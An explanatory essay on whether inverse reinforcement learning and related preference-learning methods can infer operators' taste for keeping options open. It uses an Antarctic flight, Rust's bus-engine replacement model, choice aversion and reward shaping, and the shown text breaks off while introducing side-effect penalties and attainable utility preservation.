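# Can preference learning recover operators' taste for keeping options open?

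## Keeping options open, and inferring preferences from logs

Preference learning is a family of statistical methods that estimate what people want from what they do. An engineer collects an expert log, which records the situations an experienced operator faced and the actions the operator took, and looks for goals that would make those actions sensible. The inferred goals can be used to forecast the operator's next choice, or as the objective for a machine that does the same job. Engineers like the approach because objectives are hard to write by hand and many of an expert's habits don't correspond to any written goal. For example, drivers leave gaps they usually turn out not to need, and pilots carry fuel they expect to land with. These habits keep options open, and it is unclear how much of the reason for them engineers can recover from a log.

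### A flight with a way back

On 7 October 2013 a Royal New Zealand Air Force Boeing 757 was due to take 117 passengers from Christchurch to Pegasus Field, a runway on the Antarctic ice. The aircraft could not hold enough fuel to fly there and back. *RNZAF Boeing 757, NZ7571, landing below published minima* (2014), the inquiry report of New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, describes how the crew dealt with this limit. The first weather observation that morning mentioned mist. Forecasters expected it to clear, but the crew delayed departure by an hour to collect more reports and see which way the weather was moving.

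After takeoff, the crew could still turn back. The flight plan marked two points of safe return, the last places from which the aircraft could reach Christchurch with its required reserves. One assumed a normal flight home at cruising altitude. The other assumed that the cabin had lost pressure, which would force the aircraft down to a level where it burns more fuel. The crew used this more cautious point as their main one. They passed it at 1244 and the ordinary one at 1325. Those 41 minutes were a safety margin, the distance from failure beyond what is strictly needed to avoid it. Until it passed the point of safe return, the flight also had reversibility, the possibility of returning to an earlier state without unacceptable loss. TAIC counted six turn-backs among the 109 flights that all operators had scheduled for that summer. Each would appear in a log as a recovery trajectory, a sequence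 that leads from a bad state back to a good one.

This crew went on because the forecast met the criteria for continuing. At 1345 they learned that fog had reached the runway. They made two approaches without seeing enough to land, holding for nearly two hours in between, and landed on the third. On the first approach they would not descend below 410 feet without sight of the runway, slightly above the published limit of 360. On the second and third they were willing to descend to 100 feet. It was the same crew, but they had run out of alternatives. Inferring a fixed floor of 410 feet from the first approach would therefore have been a mistake.

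### Reward and value

The usual model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) builds it from states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that affects the future. For the flight, the state would have to include position, fuel and the latest weather reports, and the main actions are to continue or turn back. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its size. The value function gives the total discounted reward that an operator can expect from each state onward by acting well.

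Reward is for a single step, while value also counts the rewards that may follow. The moments just before and just after the point of safe return can have the same reward, because little happens in either, but they differ in value because a safe return is possible only from the first. An operator who maximises expected total reward will therefore protect options wherever they are useful, without needing a separate reward for having them.

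### What an option is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping options open in the 1970s, largely with land in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too readily, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

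Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result in two periods. Let B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefit of developing the land and B₂(0, θ) the benefit of preserving it, where θ is something the planner learns only when the second period begins. The gain from choosing after learning θ, compared with choosing on averages, is

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

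This value is never negative, because a choice made after learning the facts does at least as well on average as the same choice made without them. Arrow and Fisher named it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Here, option value means, more broadly, the value a choice has because it leaves later choices available.

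For example, an irreversible step might yield 10 now and either 20 or −30 later, with equal odds. An operator who waits gives up the 10 but can still take the step afterwards and receive the later payoff.

| Choice now | If the later payoff is 20 | If it is −30 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the step | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 20 | 0 | 10 |

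An operator who waits will decline the step if they learn nothing, since its later payoff averages −5. If they learn which case they are in, they will take the step only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth 10 to someone who cares only about the payoffs, compared with 5 for acting.

Fisher's formula puts the option value in this example at 10, the difference between waiting with news and waiting without it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the best immediate commitment, which gives 5. Fisher argued that the environmental measure and the one investment theorists use are formally the same. That holds when waiting would be the better choice even without news, but here it would not be, so the two measures differ. The figure of 5 explains the operator's decision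 because it is what the operator gains by waiting, whereas 10 is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait.

The advantage is also fragile, because acting at once becomes the better choice if the chance of the good outcome rises above two in three or the discount factor on later payoffs falls below two thirds. Field estimates vary, as this sensitivity would suggest. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. It also reports a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

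### Instrumental and intrinsic taste

The operator in the table has an instrumental taste for open options, because they serve other goals under uncertainty. A hypothetical colleague has an intrinsic taste and values an open option beyond anything it contributes to other goals. This colleague gets a private bonus of 10 from leaving the step untaken for one period and, like the operator, waits.

Suppose the news stops coming. Waiting is now worth 0 to the first operator, who takes the step for 5. The colleague still gets the bonus of 10 and still waits. Or suppose the news arrives but the good outcome has become 80 per cent likely. Acting is then worth 20 and waiting 16, so the first operator acts, while the colleague waits and gives up 4 in ordinary payoffs. A machine that has learned the wrong taste will behave correctly until conditions change. Then it will either wait for no good reason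 or drop a precaution that its operators wanted to keep.

Telling the two apart is harder than the example suggests. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options, from which a person will later pick one item. Someone who prefers flexibility finds every set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that such choices can be explained as if the person were "uncertain about future tastes". The theorem usually counts in favour of flexibility, because it makes the preference look rational, but it also makes inference harder. If someone likes large sets for their own sake, and their choices satisfy Kreps's conditions, those choices look exactly like the choices of someone who is hedging.

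Beliefs cause a related difficulty. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier models in this tradition could not distinguish how likely a person thinks a future taste is from how strong that taste would be. In the waiting example, a 50% chance of 20 and a 25% chance of 40 make waiting worth the same. Sadowski's remedy is to let choices vary with outside information that the analyst can also see. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, also recover the discount factor and how beliefs evolve, using behaviour alone. But they rely on choices among whole consumption plans that depend on events and never end, and operators' logs contain no data that rich.

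### Three ways to infer a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its most common version, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely and that some randomness is always present. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the equations in compact form. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, and γ for the discount factor. Then

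Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of an action, including what follows it. V is the soft value function. It takes the logarithm of summed exponentials where an ordinary value function takes the maximum, so it rises with every action added to the sum. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to an obstacle or fuel remaining, and fitting means adjusting the weights until the model's expected feature totals match those in the log. Gleave and Toyer stress that randomness in the model's choices allows an expert's lapses to be treated as mistakes, whereas a model of flawless choice would give the log zero probability. They also warn that a variant that counts randomness in the environment as well as in the choices favours risky actions when outcomes are uncertain.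 This is a drawback when studying caution.

Inverse constraint learning infers which states or actions the expert treats as forbidden. The analyst typically takes the reward as known and looks for a forbidden set C, assuming that a path has probability proportional to exp(reward of the path) if it stays outside C, and zero otherwise. If the expert never takes a route that would have earned a higher reward than their own, the model places part of that route in C. This suits safety margins well in one respect, since a margin often looks like a limit that nobody crosses, but the method doesn't explain why the limit is there.

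A preference model works from comparisons. Someone looks at two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and picks one. In the Bradley–Terry form, the probability of picking ξ₁ is

exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))],

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that demonstrations and comparisons follow the same rule and differ in the set of alternatives. A comparison has two, both in plain view. A demonstration competes with every trajectory the person could have produced, and the analyst has to guess what those were. The guess matters. Williams Field lay 17 kilometres from Pegasus Field and was open that afternoon, but only to aircraft on skis. An analyst who counted it among the 757's alternatives would conclude that the crew liked landing in fog.

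In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) uses comparisons because human demonstrations are often poor, especially when a robot is hard to steer, but notes that each comparison provides little information. Comparisons can also miss option value, because the formula scores a trajectory by what happened in it, which doesn't include options that nobody used. For example, two flights can follow the same track and land in the same clear weather, one with enough fuel to turn back and one without. The model has to score them equally unless the description of each state records the fuel.

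With all three methods, the analyst must find the value of keeping options open in the data, if it is there. The alternative is to write that value into the objective from the start. Attainable utility preservation does this by penalizing actions that change how well other goals could still be achieved.

### Prediction, identification, transfer

Judging whether such a model has captured an operator's taste for options means assessing prediction, identification and transfer separately. Prediction is the easiest to check, by holding back part of the log and seeing whether the model gives high probability to the actions in it. Identification is whether any amount of such data could single out one explanation. Transfer is whether the learned reward or constraint still works when the task, the machine or the environment changes.

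The waiting example separates them with little algebra. Suppose the reward has two weights, one on payoffs and one on keeping the step available for a period, and randomness affects only the first choice. When news arrives, waiting beats acting by 5 in payoffs and keeps one option open, so the log-odds of waiting are 5 times the payoff weight plus the option weight. An operator with weights of 1 and 0 waits 99.3 per cent of the time. So does an operator with weights of ⅓ and 10⁄3, who has the same bonus of 10 as the colleague above. Both sets of weights predict the log perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not favour one over the other. Without the news, the first operator waits 0.7 per cent of the time and the second 84 per cent.

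Without news, the log-odds become the option weight minus 5 times the payoff weight. Combining this with the first equation determines both weights. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) treat the general case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Demonstrations in one environment identify the reward only in part, but earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two environments can identify the rest if actions have different enough effects in each. Villin and colleagues measure transfer by letting a machine act on the learned reward in each environment, scoring it by the expert's true reward, and recording the worst shortfall from the best possible score.

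One of the ambiguities they describe bears directly on options. An analyst can give every state a score, say for how many options it leaves open, with a score of zero at the end. The analyst then adds to each step's reward the discounted average score of the next state, minus the score of the present state. This rewards the operator for gaining options and penalises losing them. Over a whole run the additions cancel on average, apart from the score at the start, so the best policy and the log stay the same. If the analyst stores the altered reward as a table of states and actions and moves it to a machine on which the same actions lead to different states, the additions no longer cancel, and the taste for options, which was invisible in the log, starts to change behaviour.

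States that never occur in the log also make preferences hard to infer. Gleave and Toyer note that rival reward functions often differ only in those states, and experts are good at avoiding the states where a taste for recovery would show. For example, in about 650 return flights to Antarctica since 1965, the New Zealand air force could point to only two earlier occasions on which the weather had closed in after an aircraft passed its point of safe return. Gleave and Toyer suggest asking people to compare trajectories directly, though this takes people more effort. Villin and colleagues instead choose the environments, asking for demonstrations where the remaining uncertainty matters most. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. But it assumes that the analyst has already listed the features that the reward depends on, so it cannot learn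 a preference for keeping options open if that feature is missing from the list.

In a robotics laboratory, researchers can easily vary the environment, for example by changing the friction under an object between trials. An analyst working from an old log has to use whatever variation occurred and needs to know what caused it. The air force at first let its 757s continue past the point of safe return only if the cloud base at Pegasus Field was at least 5,000 feet. After two trial flights, it judged this limit restrictive compared with those for other aircraft and operators, and lowered it to 2,000 feet. A log spanning the change would show crews continuing under cloud that would previously have made them turn back, even though their own preference for keeping that option may not have changed.

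## Bus engine replacement: what the standard choice model assumes

For decades, economists have studied a log from a bus garage in Madison, Wisconsin, where Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance, decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, worked out what costs would make Zurcher's decisions sensible. Replacing an engine that still runs costs thousands of dollars now but provides a safety margin against a breakdown on the road. Rust used a dynamic logit model, which has the same choice rule as maximum-entropy IRL. That rule builds in a preference for having options, which complicates any attempt to detect that preference in a log.

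### Inferring a manager's costs

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust's main estimates use the 104 newest buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements. Across the whole fleet, replacement came after about five years and 216,000 miles on average, but the mileage ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. No fixed mileage limit could produce that spread, so Rust supposed that Zurcher also acted on things missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running well, or a lack of free service bays.

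The state in the model is x, the mileage since the last replacement, in bins of 5,000 miles. Write c(x) for a month's operating cost at that mileage, RC for the cost of replacing the engine, and γ for the discount factor. The values of the two choices are

Q(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ · E[V(next x)]

Q(x, replace) = −RC − c(0) + γ · E[V(next x after a fresh start)].

To each of these Rust added a random shock, which Zurcher sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a particular skewed distribution, the extreme value distribution, then

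V(x) = log[exp Q(x, keep) + exp Q(x, replace)]

probability of replacing = exp(Q(x, replace) − V(x)).

The likelihood of the log is a product over all buses and months. Each month contributes the probability of Zurcher's decision and the probability of the mileage the bus then ran. Rust's program searched for the costs that maximized this product, and it solved for V again for every trial set of costs.

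Assuming that operating costs rise linearly with mileage and that the monthly discount factor is 0.9999, Rust estimated RC for the pooled buses at 9.76, in units of the random shocks. Rust knew that a replacement cost $8,062 on average, so one unit is worth about $826, and the estimated monthly operating cost rises by about $2.17 for every 5,000 miles. With a discount factor of 0, it rises by about $78. This figure is higher because a short-sighted manager would need a large saving this month to justify a new engine, rather than small savings added up over years.

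The cost c(x) also combines ordinary maintenance with the probability of a breakdown multiplied by what Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost, including lost goodwill among passengers. Rust had no data on breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total and could not distinguish a manager who thought breakdowns likely from one who thought them expensive. The same difficulty in separating beliefs from preferences affects other safety margins.

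To test whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, Rust compared how well the two discount factors fit the data under several assumptions about the shape of c(x). These are some of the log-likelihoods for the pooled buses, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Shape of operating cost | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
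| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any shape | −261.64 | −261.64 |

When the cost curve is a straight line, the far-sighted model fits clearly better. Ferrall (2023) corrected a rounding error in the original coding of mileage in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and found almost the same test results, with p-values of 0.0003 for the pooled buses, 0.029 for the newer ones and 0.052 for the older ones. But the advantage shrinks as the cost curve becomes more flexible, and with a cubic the short-sighted model fits very slightly better. When the curve can take any shape, the two models fit equally well. The evidence that Zurcher planned ahead therefore depends on an assumption about costs. This matters because a manager with a discount factor of 0 cannot have an instrumental taste for keeping options open.

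### The same rule in machine learning

Rust's equations become the three equations for Q, V and the choice probability in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if we allow any list of actions instead of just "keep" and "replace", and any reward instead of the costs.

The equivalence also holds for what the agent maximises. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the maximum-entropy agent as one that maximises discounted reward plus a weight times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, from 0 when it always does the same thing to log n when it picks among n actions with equal probability. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) proves that the agent in dynamic logit maximises the same sum with a weight of 1.

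Rust attributes the randomness to information that the analyst lacks, while users of IRL often attribute it to the expert's mistakes. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) offers a third account, in which looking closely at a situation takes effort and the operator decides how much to find out. The operator's behaviour still follows the dynamic logit formula, except that each action's payoff includes an extra term favouring actions the operator usually takes. An analyst using ordinary dynamic logit would mistake this term for a fixed part of the payoffs. The analyst's predictions would be correct as long as the problem stayed the same, but wrong once payoffs or the frequency of different situations changed, because the extra term would change too. For instance, a mechanic who rarely finds anything wrong with young engines may hardly inspect them, but would start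 to if the garage bought a less reliable model.

### A bonus for extra exits

A modelled agent stands in a hall that leads to two rooms. The first room has one exit, the second has two identical exits, and every exit is worth 0. By the formula for V, the first room is worth log(e⁰) = 0 and the second is worth log(e⁰ + e⁰) = log 2, or about 0.69. If the rooms differ in nothing else and we ignore discounting, the odds of entering the second room are e^0.69 to e⁰, or 2 to 1, so the agent enters it two times in three. If the second room had ten such exits, the agent would enter it ten times in eleven.

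On Rust's interpretation, each exit has its own shock, and the larger of two shocks is on average larger than a single one. On the entropy interpretation, the agent gets log 2 by picking an exit at random. Either way, the bonus depends on how the analyst lists the actions. An analyst who splits "turn left" into "turn left slowly" and "turn left quickly" makes every state where a left turn is possible more attractive, even if the expert sees no difference.

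Suppose the expert enters both rooms equally often. To fit this behaviour, the analyst's program must give the two-exit room a reward of −0.69, which cancels the built-in bonus. If an engineer then gives this reward to a machine that only maximises total reward, the machine will always choose the room with one exit, avoiding extra options to which the expert was indifferent. This distortion matters more when the shocks are large relative to the real stakes. On Rust's scale, the log 2 bonus is worth about $573, which is small compared with the cost of a new engine but large compared with a month's extra running costs. If an expert's choices are very consistent, the shocks are small and so is the distortion.

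Fudenberg and Strzalecki's correction is to subtract a penalty for the size of the menu, the set of available actions. If |A| is the number of actions in menu A, its value becomes

V(A) = log Σₐ exp Q(a) − κ · log |A|.

With κ = 0 this is ordinary dynamic logit, and the agent wants every addition to its menu, however poor. With κ = 1 the two-exit room has value log 2 − log 2 = 0, so the agent enters each room half the time. This agent doesn't care about duplicates and prefers to remove options that are worse than average. A person might have the same preferences if they found choosing tiring or worried about picking a bad option by accident. With κ = 2 the agent would enter the two-exit room a third of the time. In general, the agent wants a second exit added to a one-exit room if it would use the new exit with probability greater than 1 − 2^(−κ).

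An analyst can't infer κ from a single choice. Within a menu, the penalty is the same whichever option the agent picks, so it cancels and the choice probabilities are those of ordinary logit. κ matters only in choices between menus. Zurcher's records don't identify it either, because both of his actions led to another month with the same two actions. On the Antarctic flight, however, passing the point of safe return removes an action from the menu. An analyst who fitted the standard model to such flights would therefore be assuming that crews place some value on being able to turn back, even before accounting for the weather.

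An intrinsic taste for options is also hard to measure. If an operator gets a bonus of b · log |A| from having a menu A, the bonus enters the formula in the same place as the penalty, so behaviour depends only on κ − b. An operator with κ = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like the standard model with no bonus. An analyst who fits the standard model and finds no taste for options can therefore conclude only that the operator values them as much as the model already assumes.

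### Drivers in Borlänge

Knies, Lorca and Melo estimated κ in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion and Its Application to Transportation Networks* (2021), using 1,832 GPS-recorded car trips in the Swedish city of Borlänge. They treated each trip as a series of choices about which road to take next, which gave more than 37,000 choices in all. Junctions differ in how many roads leave them, so the menus vary in size. In the simplest version of the model, they estimated κ at about 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. (The paper prints it as a negative number because it adds the term instead of subtracting it.) With κ at 0.20, a driver in the hall would choose the two-exit room about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under the standard model and 50 per cent if κ were 1.

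Two larger versions of the model, which add a Link Size variable to correct for many routes sharing the same roads, gave estimates of 0.62 and 0.48. Both fit the data worse than a model with Link Size and no κ, which should be impossible because setting their extra terms to zero would reproduce that simpler model exactly. The search for the best fit probably stopped too early, so 0.20 is the safer figure.

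Even that figure may partly reflect features of the roads that the model left out. The Borlänge data had no information about traffic signals, so a driver who avoids a large junction may be avoiding the wait there. Knies and colleagues also left out the angles of turns for simplicity. Adding κ improved the fit only slightly, from 5.648 to 5.627 on a measure where lower is better, while Link Size alone brought it to 4.874. To check the method, Knies and colleagues fitted 100 artificial trips generated by a model without choice aversion, and got an estimate of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.36. So the κ estimated from a small log can be sizeable even when the true value is zero, though the standard error does show that the estimate is imprecise.

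Knies and colleagues say the standard model includes an intrinsic taste for having many options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki treat this taste as instrumental, because any option may turn out to have a good shock. The formula is the same in both accounts, so route data like these could not show which is right.

### Why the same agent decides early

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) shows that an agent in the standard model tends to decide early, even though it likes large menus and waiting would keep the menu open.

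Their example is a student with offers from two PhD programmes. The student will attend both visit days in any case and can commit to a programme before or after them. The programme starts on the same date either way, so waiting has no downside and may be informative. A rational student waits unless the visits could not change the decision. The agent in the standard model commits early more than half the time.

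In the simplest case, the two programmes are equally good on average. Choosing between two equal actions is worth log 2, or about 0.69, to the modelled agent at the moment of choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, an early choice one period from now is worth 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62, and a late choice two periods from now is worth 0.81 × 0.69 = 0.56. The agent therefore plans to choose early about 52 per cent of the time, whereas the rational student would never plan to choose early. Frick and colleagues also prove that when the programmes differ in average value, larger shocks make the agent keener to commit early, even though more uncertainty ought to make waiting more valuable.

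The trouble arises because the standard model attaches shocks to actions, such as "commit to the first programme now". Each action gets a fresh shock unrelated to what attending the programme would be like, so a student misses nothing by committing before the visits. Frick and colleagues compare this with a model that attaches shocks to the outcomes themselves. In that model, waiting lets the student learn about the programmes before choosing, and the option value is never negative.

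This also explains how an agent can like both large menus and early decisions. It receives a payoff of log 2 whenever it chooses between two equal actions. Only one of the two rooms offered that payoff, so the agent preferred it. The student gets the payoff once on either timetable, and discounting favours the earlier date. The calculation leaves out the chance to learn something, which is what makes waiting worthwhile to a real student. Raising κ can't fix this. With κ above 1, the payoff from choosing becomes negative, so the agent usually waits, but it then also prefers the room with one exit.

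The criticism applies only to information that the analyst hasn't recorded. If the state includes the latest weather report, the model averages over future reports when it calculates E[V], so it assigns value to waiting for news. In Zurcher's case, the state contained only mileage. Rust assumed that, given the mileage, one month's shocks are independent of the next month's. If Zurcher ever put off a replacement to find out whether a strange noise would go away, the model would have treated the delay as chance.

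Misplaced shocks can also bias estimates of patience. Frick and colleagues consider a customer who can buy a product today, or wait and choose between it and an alternative tomorrow. Patients who turn down an organ in the hope of a better one face a similar problem. Suppose the true shocks belong only to the products, but the analyst's model also adds one to waiting. The model then treats the first choice as noisier than it is. To match the share of people who wait, the analyst has to exaggerate the difference in value between buying and waiting. The estimated discount factor is therefore too low if most people buy at once and too high if most wait. For the usual bell-shaped distributions of shocks, more data will not remove the error.

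Analysts accept these faults because shocks to actions give every action some probability. If only outcomes have shocks, the model may give some actions a probability of zero, and a single such action in the log rules the model out. Frick and colleagues point out that many stopping problems don't have this difficulty. The economist Ariel Pakes, for example, used only shocks to payoffs in his 1986 study of patent renewals. For other problems, they suggest including both kinds of shock and estimating the weight of each.

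### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the choice rule is exactly right, many rewards fit the same log. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and suppose that the log is long enough to reveal it exactly. Rearranging the equations for Q and V gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(next state)].

The log supplies only the first term on the right. The analyst can choose any value of V for each state, and the formula will return a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly.

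The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward is then log π(a|s), and γ drops out of the formula, so this reward fits with any discount factor, including zero. It describes an operator who ignores the future and likes each action as much as its frequency suggests. Such an operator might turn back before every point of safe return from habit alone. Without some restriction on the reward, no amount of behaviour in one environment can rule out this explanation or determine the discount factor. Rust's table shows the same problem in real data, where the two discount factors fit equally well once the cost curve can take any shape.

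The other choices of V lead to the ambiguity that Villin and colleagues describe, in which an analyst scores each state for the options it leaves open. It is known as potential-based shaping, and the computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, the bonus for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). To see why it leaves behaviour unchanged, try the guess that the value of each state falls by Φ(s). The new value of an action is then

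r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, so Q falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The log of the summed exponentials of Q, which is V(s), then also falls by Φ(s), and this confirms the guess. The probability exp(Q − V) is therefore unchanged. An agent that always takes the best action also behaves as before, because the ranking of the actions is the same.

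The two rooms illustrate this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the two-exit room has a score of 10 and everything else has a score of 0. Entering the room adds a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving subtracts 10 one step later, which is also worth 9 from the hall. The agent therefore chooses the room 65 per cent of the time, just as it would without the bonus. (Discounting makes this figure lower than two in three.) If the agent instead gets a bonus of 1 for every step that starts in the two-exit room, leaving does not cancel the bonus, and the agent chooses the room 82 per cent of the time.

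A shaping bonus therefore leaves no sign in the log, but a liking for having options at every step does, provided that some actions keep more options open than others. From the log, an analyst can tell that the operator values the two-exit room more than its exits explain. To tell whether the operator likes having a choice or likes the view from that room, the analyst must already know the rest of the reward or be able to compare several rooms.

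Skalse and Abate identify exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from behaviour when the discount factor, the environment and the degree of randomness are all known. The only such changes are shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. These changes are harmless in the original environment because they don't affect the ranking of all possible policies.

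They can stop being harmless if the analyst has one of the known quantities wrong. Suppose the stored reward contains a shaping bonus built with a discount factor γ, and an engineer trains a machine on it with a lower discount factor γ′. The bonus can be rewritten as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for the new machine and has no effect. The remainder is a reward at every step for reaching states with many options. If γ is 0.99, γ′ is 0.9 and a state has a score of 10, the machine receives 0.9 each time it arrives there. It will seek states with many options because of a term that had no influence on the expert. If its discount factor were higher than the expert's, it would avoid them. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that very mild errors of this sort in IRL can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

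### Adding environments, experts and menus

A second environment can narrow things down if the expert's reward is the same in both. The formula for r must then give the same answer twice:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)].

The unknowns are V₁ and V₂, two numbers for each state. Each state-action pair supplies one equation, so with two actions there are as many equations as unknowns. One ambiguity always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change choices. If actions have different enough effects in the two environments, the equations determine everything else, consistent with the two-environment result that Villin and colleagues build on. If the environments are too similar, the second set of equations mostly repeats the first.

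A second expert helps under similar conditions. If both experts have the same reward, discount factor and environment, they will behave alike, and the second only adds more data of the same kind. If they share a reward but one is known to be less patient, the two sides of the equation have different values of γ, and comparing the experts can be as useful as observing a new environment. In practice, it is hard to know that the experts differ only in patience.

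Varied menus can also identify the discount factor and κ. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that if choices follow their model, each has only one possible value, and payoffs are fixed up to a constant. They assume that the payoff from an outcome doesn't depend on the menu that comes after it, which rules out pure habit as an explanation. They also need choices in which the agent gives up future options without changing its present outcome. An experimenter could set up such choices, for instance by asking people to pick between a flexible ticket and a fixed one at the same price. Operators seldom face them, because giving up an option at work usually saves time or money.

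In their customer example, Frick and colleagues make the milder assumption that the product's average payoff is the same today and tomorrow. Any difference in how people treat the two dates must then come from discounting. Rust's straight-line cost curve similarly limited how much of Zurcher's behaviour the costs alone could explain.

A clean comparison is hard to find even within Madison's own fleet. The newer and older buses differed in both environment and reward, so the equation for two environments does not apply. The newer buses ran more miles each month. A new engine for them also cost $9,499 instead of $7,513, yet Zurcher replaced their engines 57,600 miles sooner on average than those of the 1975 buses. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs must have risen faster with mileage, because replacing the more expensive engines earlier would otherwise make little sense.

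## Attainable utility preservation: options written into the reward

An engineer who has no clean comparison to learn from can write the value of open options directly into a machine's reward instead of inferring it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argued for this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They thought it unclear how well a machine could learn a general habit of avoiding needless damage from demonstrations or feedback, since that would depend on how varied the examples were. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. With such a penalty, the engineer needs no expert log but has to decide what counts as an option and how much it is worth.

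### Counting the states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step, so that the machine receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b).

Here d measures how far the new state s′ is from a baseline state b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crossing a room can break a vase on the shortest path or walk around it. In the other, a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. With a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it walks around the vase because the detour takes only a little longer.

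The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, the penalty is at its maximum, and the robot has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability solves this by considering every state. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the quickest route takes from x to y, or 0 if there is no route. (If chance affects the route, R is the best achievable average.) Then

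d(s′, b) = average over all states y of max{R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0}.

Each further vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

### From states to goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures options by the goals a machine can pursue instead of the states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that the designer has probably written the reward slightly wrong and will want to correct it later. The correction will be useless if the machine has already wrecked the equipment it needs. Because the designer doesn't know the correct reward, the machine preserves its ability to pursue a set of other rewards, which may also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

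The designer first picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the machine learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted total it could collect under goal i by taking action a now and pursuing only that goal afterwards. These totals earn the machine nothing and serve only to measure what it could still do. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

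scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The absolute value makes gains in ability count as much as losses. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion, so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The weight λ determines how much task reward the machine will give up. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's suspicion that R is wrong.

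Suppose a vase stands on a shelf. Goal 1 gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the vase on the shelf, and goal 2 does the same for a table. Moving the vase takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. A goal that is already met is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a goal one move away is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

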